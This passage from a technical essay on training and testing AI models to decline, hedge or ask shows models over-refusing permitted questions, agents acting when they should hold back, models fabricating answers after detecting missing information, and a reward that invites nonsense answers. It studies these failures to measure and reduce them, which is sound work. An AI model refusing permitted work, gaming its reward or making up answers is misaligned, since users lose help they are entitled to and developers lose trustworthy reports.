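
If the learner always answers, the shortfall is proportional to 1 + L, so it is 4 times as large at a threshold of 0.75 as at a threshold of 0, and 10 times as large at 0.9. Because the learner is choosing between two answers, the option to decline does not help at thresholds up to 0.5. Above that, how much it helps depends on what there is to learn.

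When the facts to be learned are unrelated, the learner can identify which ones it has never seen and decline those. Declining halves the shortfall at a threshold of 0.75 and cuts it to a fifth at 0.9. With declining, the shortfall is only twice what it was at a threshold of 0, however high the threshold is.

Declining helps much less when a general rule has a few exceptions. For instance, most pairs of medicines are safe together but some are dangerous, and a learner cannot tell which of the pairs it has never seen are dangerous. If it declines to answer for all of them, it withholds many correct answers. When the exceptions are rare enough, the option to decline reduces the shortfall by less than half. At the patient's error cost of 30, the shortfall is still more than 15 times as large as at an error cost of 0, and the learner needs roughly that many times as many examples to make up for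 it.

A language model can use general knowledge of pharmacology to guess which pairs are risky, so it should need fewer examples than in this worst case. Even so, a developer who trains for high stakes should probably put more effort into collecting the exceptions than into adjusting the penalty.

### Training a model to state honest probabilities

For hedging, the training signal has to reward accurate statements of confidence. The usual tool is a proper scoring rule, which gives the best expected score to a forecaster who states the true probability. The Brier score is the standard example. If an answer has a probability p of being right and the model states q, the expected penalty is

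p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term does not depend on q, so the expected penalty is smallest when q = p. If the answer about the two medicines has a 60% chance of being right, the expected penalty is 0.24 for stating 60%, 0.33 for stating 90% and 0.40 for stating 100%.

A model trained only on the Brier score would learn to give nonsense whenever it was unsure, because it also chooses the answer. An answer given with an honest confidence of 30% has an expected penalty of 0.21, while a nonsense answer with a stated confidence of 0% has no penalty. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) fixes this by adding 1 for a right answer. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model honestly states that confidence, the expected reward is then p − p(1 − p) = p², which is highest for the answer most likely to be right.

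Other proper scoring rules may not work with the same bonus. With the logarithmic score, an answer given with an honest 30% confidence has an expected reward of 0.3 − 0.61 = −0.31, while a nonsense answer given with 0% confidence again scores 0. Damani and colleagues prove that their approach works with any proper scoring rule with limited rewards and penalties, if the bonus for a right answer is large enough.

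Wu, Liu and colleagues reached the same reward by a different route. They imagined users whose thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1, each of whom accepts an answer if the stated confidence q is at least their threshold. On their scale, a right answer earns 1, a wrong one loses 1, and declining earns 2t − 1, which makes t the best threshold. Averaging over all the users gives

- 2q − q² if the answer is right
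- −q² if it is wrong

This is identical to the Brier reward with the bonus, since 2q − q² = 1 − (1 − q)², so training with that reward is equivalent to training for all these users at once. Like the average EURO score, the reward weights every threshold equally. A developer who is more concerned about patients could give high thresholds more weight.

Damani and colleagues tested their reward on Qwen2.5-7B, using questions from which they had sometimes removed the paragraphs needed for an answer. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards only right answers, left an average gap of 37 percentage points between confidence and accuracy. The new reward reduced this to 3 points, and accuracy hardly changed (62.1% instead of 63.0%). On six other sets of questions, the gap was 46 points with ordinary training and 21 with the new reward. Despite this large improvement, a patient who needs 97%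 could not rely on a figure that is typically off by 21 points.

Wu, Liu and colleagues found similar results. They trained a model with 4 billion parameters on maths and tested it on very hard competition problems. The chance that it gave a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one rose from 72% to 90%, compared with 71% for GPT-5. On obscure factual questions, which it had not trained on, this chance rose from 56% to 70%. But it got only 6% of these questions right, and its confidence was still about 46 points off. Training on maths had made the model better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones on a new subject, but had not made its stated percentages accurate there.

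Training a model to report its confidence also avoids the collapse described above, because the model always answers and the developer applies the threshold afterwards. With the same mix of questions that had caused the collapse, Che and colleagues' small model answered about 80% of questions, up from 47%, and its accuracy rose too. But they read the confidence from the model's internal activations and did not test percentages that the model writes itself.

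If a developer needs only one tolerance for error, training directly for it may still be better. On the maths problems, Mohamadi and colleagues found that models trained for a particular penalty scored higher at every penalty above zero than a model trained to state its confidence. Well-calibrated confidence also helps only if people react to it sensibly, which listener-aware training such as *LACIE* aims to address.

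### Training a model to ask

A reward for a single reply cannot measure whether a question was worth asking, because the benefit comes only after the user responds. *Learning to Clarify* (2024) therefore trains on whole conversations. It first builds pairs of replies that take different actions, such as asking a question or answering at once. Training makes the better action more likely and the worse one less likely. The model then keeps learning from its own replies.

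*Abstain-R1* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a model with 3 billion parameters on questions that are clearly worded but lack the information needed for a reliable answer. The model earns a reward for declining and another for then giving a correct clarification. Training improved both behaviors while preserving performance on questions the model could answer. A similar reward could teach an assistant to say which fact about the user's situation it lacks.

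Models often detect that a question is missing information and answer it anyway. *AbstentionOPSD* (Li and Gu, 2026) gives the example of a question that asks for the price of a payphone call but omits the initial rate. When Qwen3-4B identified such a gap in its reasoning, it still made up an answer 42.7% of the time. Li and Gu instructed a frozen copy of the model to abstain if a question was unanswerable, then trained the original to respond as the copy did, but without the instruction. They trained it on only the payphone question, for ten updates.

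The share of unanswerable questions that the model handled correctly rose from 47.0% to 86.1%, including questions about history and science. Made-up answers after it had detected a gap fell to 4.5%. Li and Gu saw no improvement when they trained on the same payphone question with the missing rate restored. The model's activations distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions equally well before and after training, so training mainly changed how often it acted on the gaps it detected. It also began to decline 3.2% of answerable questions, up from none. The method does not involve error costs, but the results suggest that training a model to point out a gap may take very little data.

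To train an assistant to ask about stakes, a developer would need simulated users, with the harm an error would do to each one hidden from the assistant. The reward for each conversation would be the value of the final outcome to that user, minus k, the burden of being asked. In the two-group example, with a confidence of 0.6 and k = 0.1, the average rewards are as follows.

| Assistant's policy | Student (95%) | Patient (5%) | Average |
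|---|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 0.40 | −11.40 | −0.19 |
| Decline at once | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask, then answer or decline | 0.30 | −0.10 | 0.28 |

Asking about the stakes is best on average, but answering at once earns more reward with the students, who are 19 out of 20 users. If training compares conversations in groups of eight, about two thirds of the groups contain no patient, and training on those groups teaches the model to skip the question. The developer could make half of the simulated users patients, then multiply the patients' rewards by 0.1 and the students' by 1.9 so that each kind of user keeps its original weight. Some simulated users should also understate their stakes or ignore the question, so that the assistant learns not to rely too heavily on the user's reply.

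### Training on stakes that users do not state

The methods above either fix the error cost or state it in the prompt. None trains a model to infer the stakes from context and adjust its threshold, so a developer who wanted this would need a new kind of training data.

The natural format for the training data is a set of prompts that contain the same question but differ in what is at stake, each labeled with the cost of an error and the cost of declining. Pharmacists could supply these labels for questions about medicines, much as *UtilityBench* attaches costs to its test questions. The last column below is for an assistant that is 60% sure of its answer.

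| What the user adds to the question | L | C | Threshold | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It's for a quiz tomorrow." | 0.5 | 0 | 0.33 | Answer |
| The same, with several spelling mistakes | 0.5 | 0 | 0.33 | Answer |
| "I'm about to take both." | 30 | 0 | 0.97 | Decline |
| "My child needs both tonight and I can't reach a pharmacist." | 30 | 20 | 0.32 | Answer |
| Nothing | 1.975 | 0 | 0.66 | Decline |

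Every subject should appear at both high and low stakes. Otherwise the model could learn to treat all medical questions as serious and all trivia as unimportant, ignoring the user's situation. The version with spelling mistakes teaches the model to disregard spelling, which should not matter. The version with no clue about the stakes uses the mean error cost from the two-group example.

A developer could use the labels as hidden rewards in reinforcement learning. But models trained that way have mostly ignored penalties even when the prompt stated them, and clues in a conversation are harder to use than a stated number. A better approach is probably to train one component to predict L and C from the conversation and another to estimate the chance that the answer is right, then have ordinary software apply the threshold.

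If the developer scores the predicted costs by squared error, the model learns to predict the mean error cost, which the threshold formula uses. With absolute error, it learns the median instead. For the question with no clue, the median is 0.5, because 95% of users are students. The assistant would then use a threshold of 0.33 and answer everyone, at an average loss of 0.19 per user.

Li and Gu's method suggests an alternative that takes fewer resources. A frozen copy of the model would have the stakes in its instructions, and the trained copy would learn to respond the same way from the conversation alone. This can work only if the frozen copy handles stated stakes well, which many models do not. The developer could instead use the software's decisions as the target replies, as in *R-Tuning* but with a threshold that depends on each prompt's labels.

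## How to tell whether an assistant declines too often

A model that declines every question never gives a wrong answer, so a developer who watched only the error rate could mistake a training collapse for a success. Some published scores have the same weakness. *CLINIC* (Ghosh, Sridhar and colleagues, 2025), a set of medical tests in 15 languages, measures honesty by how often a model admits to being unsure instead of giving a wrong answer. In Russian, Vietnamese and Bengali, Gemini 1.5 Flash averaged about 95%, while three specialised medical models averaged 40% to 42%. A model that replied "unsure" every time would score 100%, even if it could have answered many of the questions.

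*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with two imaginary models. The first answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, so it answers 4.95% of all questions correctly and 0.05% incorrectly. The second answers 80% and gets 90% of those right, so it answers 72% of all questions correctly and 8% incorrectly. These figures don't show which model is better at choosing what to decline, because the second might also be right 99% of the time on the 5% of questions it is surest of.

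Any single score must assign a value to declining. Accuracy over all questions counts a non-answer as a mistake. The error rate over all questions counts it as a right answer, so a model can improve its error rate by declining questions at random, as Zhang and colleagues point out. Subtracting wrong answers from right ones scores a non-answer halfway between a right answer and a wrong one.

### A worked example with 100 questions

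Suppose a tester gives an assistant 100 questions about medicines and tells it to answer them all. It correctly answers 39 of the 40 questions it is surest of, 18 of the next 20, 12 of the 20 after that and 5 of the last 20. The table shows what happens if the assistant instead declines the questions it is least sure of. The last three columns give the total value to users who lose different amounts from an error, with C, the loss from a non-answer, set to 0.

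| Questions answered | Right | Wrong | Correct answers withheld | L = 0.5 | L = 3 | L = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 74 | 26 | 0 | 61 | −4 | −706 |
| 80 | 69 | 11 | 5 | 63.5 | 36 | −261 |
| 60 | 57 | 3 | 17 | 55.5 | 48 | −33 |
| 40 | 39 | 1 | 35 | 38.5 | 36 | 9 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 74 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An assistant that answers only 40 questions gets 2.5% of its answers wrong. This suits the patient, whose error cost is 30, but the student would gain 25 units if it answered 80, and a user with an error cost of 3 would gain 12 if it answered 60. The right number also depends on C, the user's loss from each non-answer. If C is 1, the user with an error cost of 3 is best served by 80 answers.

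The assistant that answers 40 questions withholds 35 correct answers. For the user with an error cost of 3, 18 of these are lost to over-refusal, because they belong to a group of 20 questions that the assistant should have answered. The other 17 are mixed in with 23 wrong answers, and only someone with the answer key could separate them. The number of withheld correct answers is therefore an upper limit on how many of them the assistant should have given.

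If the assistant declined 60 questions at random, its wrong answers would fall from 26 to about 10. This would greatly lower the error rate over all questions, but the answers it did give would be no more reliable.

### Comparing assistants at the same coverage

To compare two assistants fairly, a tester can adjust their thresholds until they answer the same share of questions, then see which gets fewer wrong. Matching their selective risk and comparing coverage shows over-refusal more directly. If both get 5% of their answers wrong, but one answers 60 questions and the other 45, users of the more cautious one get 15 fewer answers, and the answers they do get are no more reliable. Matching is unnecessary when one system answers more questions and gets a smaller share of them wrong, as the trained selector in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* did on trivia questions.

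At equal coverage, a lower error rate can come from giving better answers or from declining the right questions. Zhang and colleagues separate the two by comparing each model with the version before training:

errors left = original errors − net errors corrected − original errors withheld

Researchers compared *TruthRL*, a reinforcement learning method that rewards right answers and penalises wrong ones, with filters applied to the same models before that training. They used three models and three sets of factual questions. On average, 84.3% of the questions the trained models declined were ones the original model had got wrong. The figure was 59.5% for a filter based on the probabilities of the original model's words, and 84.6% for one that checked whether repeated answers agreed in meaning. The trained models had a lower error rate than the second filter because they answered better, so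 that lower rate was not evidence of better judgment about when to decline.

Şenol (2026), in *When Should LLMs Abstain?*, reports a much lower share of useful non-answers. The paper tests a method in which a model lists the facts it needs for an answer, rates how well it knows each one, and answers only if the average rating reaches a threshold. Eleven models took a test of 817 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions. When they had to answer everything, they got 13.1% wrong. With a threshold of 0.9, they answered 87.6% of the questions, and wrong answers fell to 8.9% of the total. Each model declined about 100 questions. Only 31.3% of these were questions the model had got wrong when it had to answer, and in the other 68.7% it withheld a correct answer. Two variants of the method raised the 31.3% slightly, to 34.4% and 36.0%.

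When the method declined, it avoided an error 31.3% of the time, compared with 13.1% for declining at random. Whether 31.3% is too low depends on the error cost. The method gave up about 2.2 correct answers for each error it avoided, so with C = 0 it benefits users whose error cost is above 2.2. With C = 1, the break-even error cost rises to 5.4. The same referrals would therefore leave the student worse off and the patient better off.

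An average can also hide unnecessary refusals near the threshold. When Şenol raised the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9, coverage fell by 6.1 percentage points and wrong answers by 1.6. If the remaining answers stayed the same, only about a quarter of the additional refusals avoided a mistake. Raising the threshold was therefore worthwhile only for users whom a wrong answer harms more than about 2.8 times as much as a correct answer helps.

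### Questions that have no answer

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) contains more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. The questions rest on false premises, concern things nobody knows, or depend on personal opinion, events after the model's training, or details the user has left out. In one example, a user asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram but does not mention the dog's weight.

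The main measure is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains. A model that always abstains has a recall of 100%, so Kirichenko and colleagues also calculate precision, the share of its abstentions that fall on unanswerable questions. The models they tested, which date from 2025 or earlier, generally had high precision. But precision depends heavily on the proportion of questions that are unanswerable. If 90% of a test is unanswerable, a model that always abstains has a precision of 90%. The share of answerable questions that the model declines does not depend on that proportion.

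Kirichenko and colleagues count an answer with caveats as an abstention, so their figures do not separate hedging from declining. A developer studying over-refusal would have to grade the two separately, because a hedged answer still gives a student something to write down.

An assistant could score perfectly on unanswerable questions and still decline too often. *PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) tests models on more than 60,000 invented names for things that do not exist, such as a conference called "Methods in Intelligent Human". Of six small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B made up information least often, in 7.3% and 9.1% of replies, compared with 73.3% for Gemma 3 12B. But models that abstained more often on invented names also tended to abstain more often on real ones, so a high abstention rate on this test may partly reflect a general reluctance to answer.

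In *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) deliberately made three small open models more reluctant to answer. They found a direction in the models' activations that distinguished unanswerable questions from answerable ones, and strengthened it while the models wrote. The abstention rate rose to 88–98% on subjective, ambiguous and time-sensitive questions, where abstaining is appropriate. It also rose from 8–14% to 64–90% on 50 conversational openers that gave the models no reason to abstain. For example, Llama 3.1 8B normally answered "Hey man, what's up?" with a friendly line about being there to help, but after the change it replied that there was no prior conversation or context. A developer who tested only unanswerable questions would have seen a large improvement and missed the increase in needless abstentions.

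Testing with pairs of nearly identical tasks prevents a model from scoring well through general caution. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes 263 such pairs for agents, which are models that use software tools to do things such as book flights or send email. In each pair, the agent should carry out one task but not the other, which differs in a single detail that makes acting wrong, such as a contradictory instruction about rebooking. The agent gets credit only if it handles both tasks correctly, so an agent that always acts or always declines scores 0%. An agent that chose at random, without looking at the task, would score at most 25% on average.

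Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest of the 17 models, at 59.5% and 59.4%. Gemini acted correctly on 90.5% of the tasks it should have carried out and held back on 65.4% of those it should not. Opus scored 76.5% and 79.0% on the same measures. A developer worried about over-refusal would look first at the tasks Opus should have carried out but got wrong, although some of those failures may reflect a lack of skill. Across all 17 models, the averages were 80.6% and 59.1%, so the models failed more often by acting when they should have held back.

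The models were also no more careful when an action would change something, such as deleting a file or sending money. They correctly held back on 58.5% of these tasks, compared with 61.8% of tasks that asked only for information. Whether an action changes something is only a rough guide to the stakes, but the result is consistent with many of the earlier experiments, in which models responded weakly to stated penalties.

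### Putting a price on declining

A tester can combine wrong answers and needless non-answers in one score by assigning each a penalty. *UtilityBench* (Lei et al., October 2026) does this with 15,000 questions. Half have answers, and the other half are unanswerable questions from AbstentionBench. A system earns 1 point for answering correctly or for declining an unanswerable question. It loses L points for a wrong answer, where L varies by question, and 2 points for declining an answerable question. The final score runs from 0 for the worst possible system to 1 for the best.

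The penalty of 2 represents the extra work that a needless non-answer creates, for example for a customer support team with limited time. The median penalty for a wrong answer on the test is also 2, so on half of the questions a wrong answer is penalized no more than a needless non-answer. If a model knew that one of these questions had an answer, it should always guess. For a question where the penalty for a wrong answer is 14.6, the threshold formula requires 81% confidence.

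Lei and colleagues tested 20 models with little or no reasoning and told them to answer only if they had enough information and were confident. GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered 74.97% of the answerable questions, compared with 60.83% for GPT-5, but its utility score was slightly lower. Readers can use the published rates to calculate how many answerable questions each model declined.

| Model | Answerable: right | Answerable: wrong | Answerable: declined | Unanswerable: declined | Utility score |
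|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 60.8% | 25.1% | 14.1% | 79.6% | 0.735 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 75.0% | 22.3% | 2.7% | 62.4% | 0.730 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 61.7% | 15.6% | 22.7% | 91.9% | 0.823 |

On the answerable questions, GPT-5.6 Sol gave more right answers and fewer wrong ones than GPT-5, and declined far less often. Its lower overall score seems to come from the unanswerable half of the test. If every error carried the test's mean penalty of about 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol would have the higher average value if fewer than about a third of the questions were unanswerable. Most assistants probably get a smaller share of unanswerable questions than that, so a developer should reweight the two halves to match real use before choosing a model by this score.

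Gemini 3.6 Flash had the highest score of all 20 models but declined almost a quarter of the answerable questions. It declined to explain what makes evidence hearsay. It also declined to name what two drinks had in common, although the text supplied with the question described both as cocktails. The same caution helped on a question about the best treatment for a woman with hand tremors, which included no diagnosis. Gemini declined, while GPT-5.6 Sol recommended propranolol.

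Letting the models reason before answering raised accuracy on the answerable questions by 7 to 18 percentage points for all four tested this way, but it also made them answer more of the questions they should have declined. MiMo V2.5's accuracy on answerable questions rose from 60.5% to 73.7%, but the share of unanswerable questions it declined fell from 82.1% to 57.6%, and its utility score dropped from 0.748 to 0.691. GPT-5.6 Luna's utility score rose by about 0.03, and the other two models' scores hardly changed. Kirichenko and colleagues found a similar effect in older models, where training for reasoning reduced abstention by 24% on average.

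The ranking of the 20 models barely changes when the penalty for a needless non-answer is between 0.5 and 4. At penalties of 8 or more, it changes more, and models that answer more readily, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, move up. A developer who is unsure what penalty to use can calculate the scores at several values and check whether the choice of model depends on it.

The scores for how much harm each error would do are harder to check because language models supplied them. Lei and colleagues showed judge models four questions at a time and asked which ones would do the most and the least harm if an ordinary adult relied on a wrong answer. A statistical model then turned these choices into harm scores ranging from 0.07 to 105. Twenty-five graduate students made the same kind of comparison for 1,500 of the questions. The correlation between the human and machine rankings was 0.71, which is fairly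 good agreement about the order.

How often judges agree that one error is worse than another is weak evidence of how much worse it is. The statistical model treats an error on one question as nine times as costly as an error on another if judges pick it as the worse one about nine times in ten. But nearly every judge would say that losing $20 is worse than losing $10, so the model would estimate a ratio far greater than two. Lei and colleagues also chose the overall scale, setting the median cost at 2 based on research on how people weigh losses against gains. The ratios and the scale both affect the threshold for each question, and therefore which non-answers count as needless.

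Six of the seven judge models were also among the 20 models tested. A model that overlooks a danger may give a careless answer and then rate the mistake as minor. Combining several judges reduces this problem unless they overlook the same dangers. For a pharmacy service, the developer could have pharmacists score the severity of a few dozen errors and rescale the judge models' scores to match.

### A test for each policy

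The four policies can make an assistant too cautious in different ways, so each needs its own test. A tester should run every test with several wordings of the instructions, because Moon found that one added line can greatly change how often a model declines.

For a fixed tolerance, the tester should count withheld correct answers separately for each group of users. This requires a second run in which the assistant gives its best guess on every question it declined. In the worked example, an assistant that answers 40 questions over-refuses 40 times for the student, 20 times for a user with an error cost of 3 and never for the patient. The tester should also compare people with the same stakes who write differently. Suppose the assistant withholds 20 correct answers when 500 questions are in fluent English and 60 when the same questions contain spelling mistakes. The threshold is the same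 for both groups, but the misspellings have lowered the assistant's confidence more than its accuracy.

To test an assistant that infers the stakes, the tester can use the same kind of prompts as for training, with each question in a high-stakes, a low-stakes and a no-clue version. The assistant's chance of answering each question correctly should lie between the student's threshold and the patient's. Suppose the assistant is right about 60% of the time on 50 such questions, and it declines 45 of the high-stakes versions but also 40 of the low-stakes ones. In the formula for misread stakes, f is 0.8 and m is 0.1, so the average value per user is 0.38 × 0.2 − 0.57 × 0.1, or about 0.02, which is barely more than if the assistant declined for everyone.

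Declining is the right default at this level of confidence, so it is not a fault in the version with no clue. A fourth version, in which the stakes are high but the user has no other source of help, would show whether an assistant treats every serious situation as a reason to decline.

An assistant that asks about the stakes can waste the user's time with questions whose answers make no difference. To find these, the tester can copy the conversation at the point where the assistant asks, give a different reply in each copy, and compare what the assistant does next. Suppose it gives the same answer about medicines to a user revising for a quiz and a user about to take them. If the assistant is 99% likely to be right, it should have answered both without asking. If it is 60% likely to be right, the question was worth asking, but the assistant failed to use the reply. If 70 out of 100 questions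 make no difference and the user loses 0.1 units from each, the total loss is 7 units. The tester should also count how often the assistant asks a question and then declines regardless of the reply, because the user has then answered a question and still gets no help.

Warnings on answers that are nearly always right are a sign that an assistant hedges too much. The tester can take a type of question that the assistant gets right 99% of the time and count how many of its answers express real doubt. "You may want to check this" is probably a fault here, since even the patient should act on such an answer, but an accurate "99% sure" is fine. If the warning leads a fifth of users to discard the answer, the average loss is about 0.20 for students and 0.14 for patients. The tester should then count the warnings on answers that are right about 60% of the time. If warnings are equally common on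 both types of answer, they are no better than a disclaimer on every answer.

For this test to show with 95% confidence that a type of answer is wrong less than 1% of the time, the tester needs about 300 answers of that type, all of them correct. Because it needs so many answers, the test is most practical for simple facts that software can check, such as whether a pharmacy sells a medicine without a prescription.
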